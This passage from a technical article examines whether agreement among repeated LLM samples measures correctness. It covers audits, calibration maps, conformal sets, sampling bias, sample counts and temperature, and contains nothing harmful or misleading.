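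These correlations somewhat understate the relationship. Correctness has only two values, so the correlation can't reach 1, and its maximum is about 0.87 when half the answers are right. AUROC does not have this limit. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, calculated it from Ding's published data and found 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME. The GPQA figures are close to the 0.656 that Arana and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions.

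The correlation was lowest for gpt-4.1, the largest model, on GPQA, even though its average agreement was the highest, at 0.89. Its majority answer was wrong on 48% of the entries with an agreement score of at least 0.8 (interval 40% to 56%). For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompting, the error rate at the same threshold was 28%. The accuracy on the remaining entries can be calculated from Ding's other figures, to within small rounding errors.

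| Model on GPQA | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Accuracy on those entries | Accuracy on the rest (calculated) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (entries paired with gpt-4.1) | 62% | 64% | 32% | 52% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, chain-of-thought | 59% | 72% | 38% | 58% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% | 48% |

High-agreement entries are more accurate in every row, but the same threshold gives accuracies from 50% to 72%. With gpt-4.1, keeping only these entries raises accuracy by just four points over accepting everything. Ding suggests that further training to suit human preferences may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the audit doesn't test this explanation.

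Requiring every sample to agree helps only a little. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in all 50 samples for 227 of 450 GPQA entries, and that answer was right 59% of the time. The published interval of 52% to 65% is probably too narrow, because the same question can appear in several entries. Fifty independent raters with the same average accuracy would almost never all choose the same wrong option.

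Many of these errors also persisted when the prompt changed. For 28% of the GPQA questions given to gpt-4.1, every student who ran the question got high agreement but at most 30% of samples correct, even though the students had written their own prompts. Some of the questions may be faulty. On one, the answer key gives B, but gpt-4.1 and all three Claude models that Ding tested chose D.

### Shuffling the options

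All 50 samples in an entry see the options in the same order, so a model's preference for one letter can raise agreement even if the model doesn't know the subject. To check for this, Ding selected 48 GPQA questions, twelve for each correct letter. Two models answered each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders, with the answer key adjusted to match. A model that chooses by content should keep choosing the same option when its letter changes.

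The majority answer had the same content in every order of the options for only 35% of questions with gpt-4.1-mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Both models also chose the letter D about 15% or 16% of the time, whichever option was there, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

After shuffling, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. A preference for certain letters can't easily explain this drop, because each letter was correct equally often in the original order, so the preference should have helped about as often as it hurt. The models may have done better on the original order because they saw some of the questions that way during training. The drop may also be chance, since the intervals for gpt-4.1-mini overlap (35% to 65% before shuffling, 19% to 41% after). The control is better evidence that answers depend on position than it is of how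 much this dependence lowers accuracy.

In text classification, the equivalent check is to change the order of the labels in the prompt between samples. If a label wins only when it is listed first, the votes will split and the agreement score will fall. This check would not detect a misconception about the content, which would lead to the same wrong label in any order.

### A smaller check on Claude models

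Ding repeated part of the audit with three Claude models from Anthropic, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples per question. The most consistent model was again not the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.8 agreement on 88% of questions but was wrong on 36% of those, and its overall accuracy was 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions, and its overall accuracy was 63%.

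Sonnet's correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74, higher than any of the twelve correlations in the main audit, so the score can sometimes work well. But the check used 48 questions, and the intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.90 for Sonnet and 0.19 to 0.67 for Opus). Ding could not control the temperature, and the Claude models reason internally even when a prompt asks for a direct answer.

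The check also suggests that separate models share some mistakes. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with an expected 38% if their errors were unrelated. Faulty questions or similar training data could explain this.

### Stopping early and routing

Ding also tested two practical uses of agreement. The first was to stop sampling once the answers had reached a consensus. In a simulation on the existing samples, this needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and the majority answer had the same error rate. For gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompting, it needed 82% fewer. This fits the critics' view, because deciding when to stop only requires knowing whether the vote is stable enough that more samples wouldn't change it.

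The second use was routing, where a cheaper model answers first and passes low-agreement questions to a more expensive one. Its best accuracy was 36%, compared with 34% when the questions to pass on were chosen at random. Always using gpt-4.1-mini gave 40%, and always using gpt-4.1 gave 33%. (Ding's table attributes these figures to GPQA, but they match the models' averages over both question sets.) Routing failed mainly because the expensive model was no better than the mid-sized one. Agreement chose questions slightly better than chance, so the result is more a warning about where to send difficult questions than evidence that agreement can't find them.

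### How far the audit reaches

The students did not record which version of each model they used, so model updates may explain some differences between entries. Ding reran the comparison between gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini with fixed versions and a single prompt, on 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. The larger model was again more consistent (0.89 against 0.82), but both were 48% accurate. The difference in their correlations was too small to distinguish from chance with that sample size.

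The student-written prompts are partly a strength, because real users also write different prompts, but they add variation unrelated to the models. The students may also have shared code or ideas, so their entries may be less independent than they look.

The difficulty of the questions limits the audit more. The models got about half of GPQA wrong, and a high-agreement bin will usually contain more errors when the overall error rate is higher. A 48% error rate on graduate-level science therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate on product reviews. The main audit also included no models trained to reason before answering, and the Claude check does not isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes errors more consistent.

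### Stable under one prompt

Agreement across repeated samples shows stability only under the prompt used. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times each at temperature 1. They used twelve reasonable versions of the task, which differed in details such as whether the prompt contained one tweet or six. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same version, 0.76 between different versions and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human labellers.

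The last figure reflects people's disagreement about what is offensive as well as model error. But the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 doesn't depend on human labels, and it shows that some model labels were stable only until the researchers changed the format. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and task version.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Ding's data. They compared pairs of 50-sample batches in which gpt-4.1-mini answered the same GPQA question. The batches came from different parts of the audit, and their prompts could differ. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one batch agreed, the other batch had a different majority answer 17% of the time (12 of 70 pairs, interval 9% to 26%). To check whether a label is stable beyond repeats of a single prompt, a user has to vary the prompt too.

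### What the critics concede

In Ding's audit, agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations, and the correlations stayed positive after corrections for multiple tests and after resampling by student or by question. If agreement showed only stability, the correlations would fall on both sides of zero, so chance is a poor explanation. Ding accepts this and recommends agreement as a rough signal for saving computation, but rejects it as a confidence score on its own. Zhang, Tang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification".

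In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions and found evidence for both sides. Their consistency score differs from plain resampling because it compares a model's original answer with its answers to three altered versions of the question, mostly reworded or reordered. They found that 60% of all errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8.

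For comparison, about 90% of all observations were above the threshold, so if consistency were unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the errors would have been there too. The error rate was 5.8% above the threshold and 34% below it, so low consistency is a strong warning sign of error. Keeping only the high-consistency answers would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

They also argue that a stricter threshold would not help, because the share of confident errors barely changes as the threshold rises. On multiple-choice questions, this is mostly a result of how the score is calculated. With four sampled answers, a three-to-one split scores 0.59 on their entropy-based scale, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1.0 selects the same unanimous items. Their result shows that an item can pass the strictest available threshold and still be wrong, but it doesn't show what a finer score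 would do.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend labelling a small sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field, to estimate how many classifications above its threshold are wrong. They do not advise abandoning these filters.

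## The case for calibrating agreement on labelled examples

A more cautious view is that an agreement score has no fixed meaning until someone compares it with labelled examples. Unanimous answers were about 88% accurate in GPT-4's annotation tasks but only 59% accurate when gpt-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions, and no calculation on the samples alone can distinguish the two cases.

Supporters of calibration accept that agreement measures stability, but argue that stability often tracks correctness on a particular task and that labelled examples can be used to measure how closely. Calibration then maps agreement scores to accuracies for one task, one model and one prompt.

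### From labelled items to a threshold

Suppose a team wants to give each of 20,000 forum posts a yes-or-no label, with ten samples per post. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random set of the posts and have people label them without seeing the model's answers, which could sway them.
2. Run the model on these posts with the same prompt, temperature and number of samples as in the full job.
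3. Measure the accuracy of the majority answer at each agreement level, and use these accuracies as the confidence values.
4. Choose the lowest agreement score at which the team will accept the model's label.
5. Check the accuracy of the accepted labels on further labelled posts that played no part in steps 3 and 4.
6. Accept the labels at or above the threshold and send the remaining posts to people.

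The results below are invented and assume 400 labelled posts. The last two columns show two ways of smoothing the observed accuracies.

| Agreement score | Labelled posts | Correct | Observed accuracy | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 11 | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 13 | 65% | 62% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 62% | 75% |
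| 0.9 | 50 | 41 | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| 1.0 | 270 | 243 | 90% | 90% | 89% |

A unanimous post now gets a confidence of 0.90 instead of 1, and a post with eight matching votes gets about 0.6 instead of 0.8.

The threshold depends on what the team wants to promise. If accepted labels must be 85% accurate on average, the team can accept every post with a score of at least 0.7, because 315 of those 370 labels are right (85.1%). The unanimous posts raise the average above 85%, even though only 31 of the 50 labels with scores of 0.7 or 0.8 are right. If every accepted label must have at least an 85% chance of being right, the team can accept only the unanimous posts, which are 67.5% of the total.

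The check in step 5 matters because the team chose the threshold that gave good results on these particular posts, and those results may be partly luck. Accuracy can differ between two random sets even when nobody has chosen a threshold. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1 on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. The majority answer was right on about 83.4% of 500 calibration questions but on 79.8% of 500 others.

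### Two ways to smooth the map

In the table, accuracy falls from 65% at a score of 0.7 to 60% at 0.8. With only 20 and 30 posts at these levels, the dip is probably due to chance. Isotonic regression removes such dips by fitting a curve that never falls as the score rises. It starts with the observed accuracy at each level and merges neighbouring levels when the higher score has the lower accuracy. Here it merges 0.7 and 0.8, which together have 31 right answers out of 50, so both get 62%. Accuracy then no longer falls between any two levels, so the procedure stops.

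Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

The 400 observed outcomes are most probable when a = 5.08 and b = −2.99. For a unanimous post, a × score + b is 2.09, which gives a confidence of 0.89. For a score of 0.8 it is 1.07, which gives 0.75.

That 0.75 is well above the 60% observed at that level. Platt scaling uses all 400 posts to fit two numbers, so a few unusual posts at one level can't move the curve far, but the curve will be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as agreement rises, so it follows the data more closely, including chance variation at levels with few posts. With only six levels and plenty of labelled posts at each, the plain table of accuracies does nearly as well as either method.

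Smoothing can't break ties, so the 27 wrong unanimous posts still get the same confidence as the 243 right ones.

### Raw scores on older models

Lyu and colleagues tested how well the agreement score, the entropy-based confidence and the margin work as probabilities without calibrating them on labelled examples. They drew 40 samples per question from eleven models at temperature 0.4, on nine datasets covering maths problems, multi-step questions, planning and relations between people. The table gives Brier scores for some of the models. Lower scores are better, and a confidence of 50% on every question would score 0.25.

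| Model | Agreement | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 |
| Olmo 7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 |
| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned and trained on human preferences | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 |

No score is best for every model. Lyu and colleagues suggest starting with the margin or entropy for models trained on human preferences, and with agreement for other models. They warn, however, that their only direct test of preference training compares two versions of Olmo.

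The margin and the entropy-based confidence may appear better calibrated than the agreement score simply because they are usually lower for the same votes, which helps whenever a model is overconfident. Calibrating on labelled items removes this advantage. On a two-label task, the three scores rank items identically, so replacing each score with the accuracy observed at that score gives an item the same confidence under all three.

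The three Olmo rows support fitting a new calibration map for each model. With each stage of further training, the agreement score became less accurate as a probability, until its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% prediction. The Brier score also depends on how often a model is right, so these figures don't isolate calibration, but they show that a raw agreement score of 0.9 means little unless you know which model produced it.

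### Learning the agreement rate without labels

Labels and repeated samples both cost money. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) try to calibrate confidence without labels, using only one sample per question once the system is in use.

In the simplest version, the model answers each calibration question twice, and the researchers record only whether the two answers match. One match is little evidence about a single question, but the average over many questions shows how often the model repeats itself at a given value of some other score. This other score should take less compute than repeated sampling, such as the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its first answer. If 200 answers have a token score near 0.7 and the second answer matches on 160 of them, a new answer with that score gets a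 confidence of 0.8. Isotonic regression fits this relationship over the whole range of scores.

Zollo and colleagues show that the error in the predicted repeat rate shrinks towards zero as the number of calibration questions grows. The guarantee covers repetition, not correctness. For answers that receive confidence C, they split the gap to correctness into two parts:

|accuracy − C| ≤ |repeat rate − C| + |accuracy − repeat rate|

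Adding unlabelled questions reduces the gap between the confidence score C and the repeat rate, but doesn't affect the gap between the repeat rate and accuracy. Suppose that, among answers with a confidence of 0.9, the model repeats itself 90% of the time but is right only 70% of the time. The confidence matches the repeat rate but is 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy, and detecting that error requires labels.

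The experiments used nine open reasoning models on maths problems and open-ended factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. Fitting token probabilities to the repeat rate cut their average ECE, measured against correctness, from 0.197 to 0.069, so agreement was a useful stand-in for correctness overall. How useful depended on the task:

| Confidence method | ECE on maths | ECE on factual questions |
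|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.037 | 0.144 |
| Predictor trained on correctness labels | 0.038 | 0.064 |

The labels brought no improvement on maths, but on factual questions, where the models were wrong much more often, the predictor with labels had less than half the calibration error of the one without. A team with a new task can't tell which case applies until it has labelled some items.

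The comparison doesn't directly test the calibration of agreement scores, because the predictor used one response per question instead of the votes. The predictor also ranked answers less well than agreement did (an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.84). Adjusting the 100-sample scores on labelled questions might have combined agreement's better ranking with the predictor's better calibration, but Zollo and colleagues don't report doing this.

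### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction also uses labelled items, but it returns a set of possible answers instead of a probability. The user chooses α, the share of sets allowed to miss the correct answer, and the method makes the sets large enough to stay within that limit. *ConU* (2024) was an early version for language models that used agreement between samples on open-ended questions.

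Mouzouni ranks an item's answers by how often each appears across the samples. On each of n labelled items, the method records the rank of the first correct answer. It then sorts these ranks from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If that rank is 2, each new item gets a set of its two most frequent answers.

The correct answer may not appear among the samples. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier sampling methods for assuming that it does, and *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes that a limited number of samples restricts how low the risk can go. To handle this, Mouzouni adds a flag meaning "none of these" after the last sampled answer. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains an acceptable answer, or includes the flag if no sample was acceptable.

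This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. With a rank limit of 2, every item whose samples all agree carries the flag, however easy the item is. If ten samples give B seven times and C three times, the set is B and C, but if all ten give B, the set is B and the flag. With GPT-4.1 on MMLU and α = 0.1, the guarantee held for 98% of the test questions, but 89% carried the flag, and the sets contained the right answer for 84%.

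For the 400 forum posts, the method would use the 361st rank, which is 2 because only 331 majority answers are right. Every split post would get the set "yes or no", and every unanimous post would get its label plus the flag. These outputs satisfy the guarantee but don't help the team decide which labels to accept.

When the list of options is fixed, a set can also include options that appear in no sample, so no flag is necessary. Yang and Liu (2025) use a guarantee of this kind in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*. They tested six open models with 20 samples per question, and report that the average share of sets without the true option stayed within the chosen limit. Including these extra options makes the sets larger, and if the true option is often missing from the samples, the method may have to return all the options.

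In both versions the guarantee applies to the set, not the majority answer. It is also an average over items, so a method can meet a 90% target overall and still miss far more often on difficult items or on one label.

### A rare label inside an accurate bin

Bin accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose a model classifies posts by whether they contain threats, its samples are unanimous on 1,000 posts, and 50 of those posts do contain threats.

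| Unanimous answer | Posts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| No threat | 950 | 925 | 97.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The bin is 95% accurate, but labelling every item "no threat" would be just as accurate. When all ten samples are "threat", the label is right only half the time. The model also misses 25 of the 50 real threats, and all ten samples are "no threat" for each of those.

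The team can fix this by building a separate map for each majority answer. It knows that answer for every new post, so it can accept unanimous "no threat" labels and send every "threat" to a person. In this example, reviewers would have 50 extra posts to read. If they made no mistakes, accuracy in the bin would rise to 97.5%, but they still wouldn't find the 25 missed threats. To learn that the model misses half of all threats, the team has to take the posts that people labelled as threats and count how many the model caught.

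A random sample contains few examples of a rare label, so the team may want to label extra posts that the model called threats. This doesn't bias the accuracy estimate for that group if the team picks the extra posts from it at random. The team must weight each group's accuracy by the group's true size to estimate the accuracy of the whole bin.

### Finding errors and fixing them

A calibrated score estimates how many of the posts below the threshold are misclassified, but not whether the next step will correct them. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, distinguishes three things that people often expect from one score: ranking right answers above wrong ones, raising accuracy by withholding doubtful answers, and turning wrong answers into right ones.

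For replacement answers, Sethi gives the change in accuracy as

share of items flagged × (e × r − (1 − e) × h)

where e is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r is the share of those wrong answers that the replacement fixes, and h is the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Among the 400 forum posts, 80 have a score below 0.9, and 33 of their labels are wrong. A second model that fixes 11 of the wrong labels but spoils 12 of the 47 right ones leaves the team with one more error than before. A person who fixes 30 and spoils 2 removes 28 errors. The agreement score found the same doubtful posts both times.

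In one of Sethi's experiments, a small Qwen model attempted 30 household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, a controller compared the model's proposed action with the model's answers to three rewordings of the prompt, and drew a new sample when too few matched. These agreement scores separated successful from failed attempts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But the controller succeeded on the same 11 tasks as the model alone, while using more than four times as many model calls.

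This shows that good ranking can occur without correction, but not that correction usually fails. Sethi didn't record how often the controller replaced an action in that experiment. In a later run with a larger model, the controllers that used this check replaced none of the answers to 60 maths problems, so the run couldn't test replacement. In a related check, only four of the 60 initial answers were wrong, too few for a statistical test that needed at least six improvements to show an effect.

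Sethi also found a problem with thresholds that split a group of tied scores. Measured accuracy was 100% on the top 30 of 50 maths answers, but the cutoff fell within a group of eight tied answers, and ordering those eight differently could have lowered accuracy to 96.7%. A threshold should therefore keep or reject all items with the same score.

### What breaks the map

The calibration map applies to new items only if they resemble the labelled ones and the model runs in the same way. Conformal guarantees formally require exchangeability, which means that swapping labelled and new items wouldn't change their joint distribution. Mouzouni lists updating the model between calibration and use as one way to violate this condition, and recommends recalibrating on fresh data. The rule that sets the number of samples must also stay the same, so a map fitted with ten samples per item doesn't carry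 over to a system that stops early on easy items.

A new prompt also requires a new mapping from agreement to accuracy. Reiter and colleagues' tweet-labelling results showed that labels that are stable under one version of a task can change under another, so editing the instructions can change which items fall in the unanimous bin.

Calibration can make confidence scores worse when the mix of items changes, even if the model and prompt stay the same. When Zollo and colleagues fitted their token-probability map on one maths dataset and applied it to another, the average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for unadjusted token probabilities. The average was 0.045 when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset. Their map predicts agreement rather than correctness, but a map fitted to correctness labels can fail in the same way.

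Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. Suppose real threats fall from 5% to 1% of the unanimous posts, while the model still catches half of them and raises a false alarm on 2.6% of harmless posts. Out of 1,000 unanimous posts, it now finds 5 threats and raises about 26 false alarms. A unanimous "threat" label is correct only 16% of the time, down from 50%, yet accuracy across all unanimous posts rises from 95% to 97%. Reviewers who see only low-agreement posts would never notice, so the team also has to keep labelling a small random share of the accepted posts.

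Errors in the reference labels distort the map from agreement to accuracy. If 5% of the labels on a two-label task are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's, a bin with a true accuracy of 98% will appear to be 93% accurate, while a bin at 60% will appear to be 59% accurate. Random label errors therefore reduce measured accuracy most in the high-agreement bin, where they can make a good threshold look unacceptable.

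Label errors that match the model's own errors make the bin look more accurate than it is, which is a particular risk when another language model supplies the labels. Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 judge answers without a reference answer, and it marked between 38% and 94% of the wrong ones as correct, depending on the dataset and the model that wrote them. GPT-4.1 both answered and labelled the questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset that invites common misconceptions. Its certified reliability was 96.8%, the highest in the paper, but that figure measures only how often GPT-4.1 marked its own answers as correct.

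## How many samples each item needs

A calibration map works only for the number of samples per item, K, that the team used to build it, so the team has to choose K at the start. Published studies use between three and 100 samples per item. The agreement score estimates the long-run share, which is the share of answers that would give the model's usual label if it answered the same item endlessly. Each extra sample costs money but makes the estimate more precise.

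### How far off one score can be

An item with two possible labels and a long-run share of 0.8 gets one label in 80% of the model's answers and the other in 20%. If the samples are independent, five of them all match 33% of the time (0.8^5 + 0.2^5), split four to one 42% of the time, and split three to two 26% of the time. The item can therefore land in the high, medium or low bin, and another five samples would put it in a different bin 65% of the time.

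The chance of a unanimous result depends on both the long-run share and the number of samples:

| Long-run share | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 0.6 | 28% | 9% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a model is evenly split between two labels on an item, three samples will all agree a quarter of the time. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) used three models to label argument structure in several genres, and each model gave the same label in all three runs for 81% to 89% of items. On a two-label task, three samples per item can't show whether a figure of 85% means that the model gives every item its most common label about 95% of the time, or that it is perfectly steady on 80% of items and evenly split on the other 20%.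 In the second case, the model would be evenly split on about 6% of the unanimous items.

### Why scores come out too high

The errors don't average out over many items, because the agreement score uses whichever label gets the most votes, and a chance run for either label raises it. The share of votes for a label chosen in advance would be right on average. The five coin flips averaged a score of 0.69, although the long-run share is 0.5. The average is still 0.62 with ten samples and 0.59 with twenty.

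Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that this upward bias exists for any number of samples unless the model always gives the same answer. In any set of samples, the winning answer has at least as many votes as the model's usual answer. The usual answer's share averages to its long-run share, so the winner's share averages at least as much. For an item with four possible answers and long-run shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is too high by 0.17 on average with two samples and by 0.04 with eight.

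*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) shows that, with two labels, the bias is largest for an evenly split item, and gives an upper limit of √(1/(2πn)), where n is the number of samples per item. Halving this limit takes four times as many samples. The detailed proof covers only even n, and the limit is slightly too low for odd n. With five samples, the limit is 0.178, but the exact bias for an evenly split item is 0.1875.

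The bias is much smaller for items whose labels vary less between samples. An item with a long-run share of 0.8 has an average share of 0.81 over five samples, so its frequent unanimous results come from random variation above and below the long-run share rather than from bias.

Confidence scores based on entropy have the same problem, because a few samples tend to understate how widely the answers vary. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows this for open-ended questions at the sample sizes researchers typically use. *SENECA* (2026) adds that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general.

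Khanbayov and Kurban suggest scoring an item by the share of sample pairs that match. Five samples form ten pairs, and a four-to-one split has six matching pairs, for a score of 0.6. This pairwise rate is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two new answers match, rather than of the long-run share. For an item with two labels and a long-run share of 0.8, that chance is 0.68. In their data, the pairwise rate averaged about 0.1 below the agreement score but separated right from wrong answers about equally well. With two labels and a fixed K, both scores put items in the same order. A calibration map can correct the agreement score's bias as long as K stays the same.

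### What a unanimous result rules out

A team sees the votes but not the long-run share, so it has to reason backwards. Suppose that before sampling, every long-run share from 0 to 1 is equally likely for a given label (a uniform prior). If all K samples then give that label, the probability that its share is below x is x^(K+1). Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound:

x = 0.05^(1/(K+1))

If all the samples for an item match, a lower bound can be put on the share of the model's answers that would give that label. Assuming a uniform prior, the share is above the bound with 95% probability. The bound is about 0.61 after five matching samples, 0.76 after ten and 0.87 after twenty. It takes 58 matching samples to reach 0.95.

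These bounds depend on the prior. If the model is very consistent on most items in a job, it is more likely to be consistent on a unanimous item than the uniform prior implies. The bounds also describe only how often the model would repeat the label, not whether the label is correct.

### What extra samples do to the high bin

Suppose a job has 1,000 items with two labels. The model is steady on 700 of them, with a long-run share of 0.99, and wavers on the other 300, with a share of 0.8. Its usual label is right for 92% of the steady items and 70% of the wavering ones. The expected contents of the high bin under several rules are:

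| Matching samples needed | Steady items in bin | Wavering items in bin | Bin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 679 | 156 | 87.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 666 | 98 | 89.2% |
| 10 of 10 | 633 | 32 | 90.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 573 | 3 | 91.9% |
| at least 19 of 20 | 688 | 21 | 91.3% |

With five samples, about one in eight items in the high bin is wavering. Requiring all twenty of twenty samples to agree removes nearly all of these, but also excludes 127 steady items because of one or two stray answers. Allowing one dissenting vote in twenty keeps more steady items than requiring five out of five, and still excludes most of the wavering ones. A team that raises K should therefore also reconsider its threshold.

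Going from five samples to twenty quadruples the cost and raises bin accuracy by two to three percentage points. The gain would be larger if the model's answers varied on more items or were less accurate on those items. There would be no gain if the model were equally accurate on items where its answers varied and items where they didn't.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested the effect of sample count on 1,050 chart questions for each of three open models that accept images. They drew each chart in eight styles and compared the answers. Depending on the model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 with two styles, 0.78 to 0.85 with four and 0.82 to 0.91 with eight. About two thirds of the improvement from two styles to eight came from going from two to four. These samples differed in the image as well as in random sampling, so repeats of one identical prompt may show a different pattern.

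In the invented job, taking more samples removes noise from the score but cannot raise the high bin's accuracy above 92%. The remaining errors are on items where the model consistently gives the same wrong label.

More samples can even make the majority answer less likely to be right, as in the earlier example of a model that is right 40% of the time. Mouzouni shows that when the model's most frequent answer is wrong, the chance that the majority answer is right falls towards zero as K grows.

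### Splitting a fixed budget

A team with a fixed number of model calls can sample many items a few times or a few items many times. Nowak works out the best split for estimating the average chance, over a whole population of items, that a new answer differs from the model's usual label. This is 1 minus the average long-run share. With m items and n samples per item, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

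1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

Here 1/(8m) covers luck in which items the team draws, 1/(πn) covers the bias, and 1/(2mn) covers randomness in the answers. For a budget of B calls, this limit is lowest when

m = √(πB/8) and n = √(8B/π)

With 1,000 calls, that means about 20 items with 50 samples each. Both numbers grow with the square root of the budget, so 4,000 calls should cover about 40 items with 100 samples each.

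The result assumes two labels, items drawn at random, and independent answers that all come from the same distribution. It minimizes an upper limit on the error rather than the error itself, and that limit allows for the largest possible bias, which occurs only when every item's answers are divided evenly between the two labels. Most classification jobs have many steady items, so the best split can be very different.

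In the invented job, the true average chance of a differing answer is 0.067. An estimate from 20 items sampled 50 times each would typically be off by about 0.021. An estimate from 200 items sampled five times each would typically be off by 0.010, because the bias is small and the error depends more on whether steady or wavering items happen to be drawn. Nowak's split is safer when the team knows nothing about the items and many could have almost evenly split answers.

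The formula is useful for a pilot study of how consistent a model is. It does not determine K for a job in which every item needs a label, or how many items people should label to measure each bin's accuracy.

### Temperature changes what the samples estimate

An item's long-run share and its chance of a unanimous result both depend on the temperature, through the softmax formula. Suppose a model answers with a single label, without reasoning first, and gives its usual label 80% of the time at temperature 1. Five samples would all agree 74% of the time at temperature 0.5, 33% at 1 and 14% at 2.

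With two labels, temperature doesn't change which items have higher long-run agreement, so unlimited samples would give the same ranking at any temperature above 0. With five samples, a low temperature makes so many items unanimous that much of the ranking consists of ties.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) had models sort 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation into five categories. They measured agreement between repeated runs at different temperatures using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For the open model GLM-5.1, kappa stayed between 0.89 and 0.92 from temperature 0 to 1, then fell to 0.74 at 1.5. At 1.5, 28 of 345 responses also failed, mostly because they weren't in the required format, so some of the drop may reflect these failures rather than uncertainty about the label.

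Google's Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 1 at temperatures 0 and 0.5, although its labels were less accurate than GLM-5.1's. When every run gives identical labels, every item has an agreement score of 1, so the score can't distinguish errors from correct labels. At temperature 2, Gemini's kappa fell to 0.88 while its accuracy declined only slightly, so a higher temperature can reveal differences between items without much loss of accuracy. The highest usable temperature depends on the model. Both runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking failed completely at 1.5.

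Users of many recent OpenAI and Anthropic models can't adjust the temperature, because the provider fixes it. A team using such a model can't reproduce a study that sampled at a temperature of 0.7 or reuse its thresholds. If the samples agree on nearly every item, the team can't raise the temperature to separate the items, so it has to draw more samples or vary the prompt.

The long-run shares can also change while the temperature stays fixed. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.7 but with it on Claude Opus 5. An unchanged program can therefore produce different agreement scores after an upgrade, and the team needs to rebuild its calibration map.

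### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

A team can also split its K calls across different wordings of the prompt. This measures how much the answer depends on the phrasing, in addition to the random variation that repeating a single prompt would measure.

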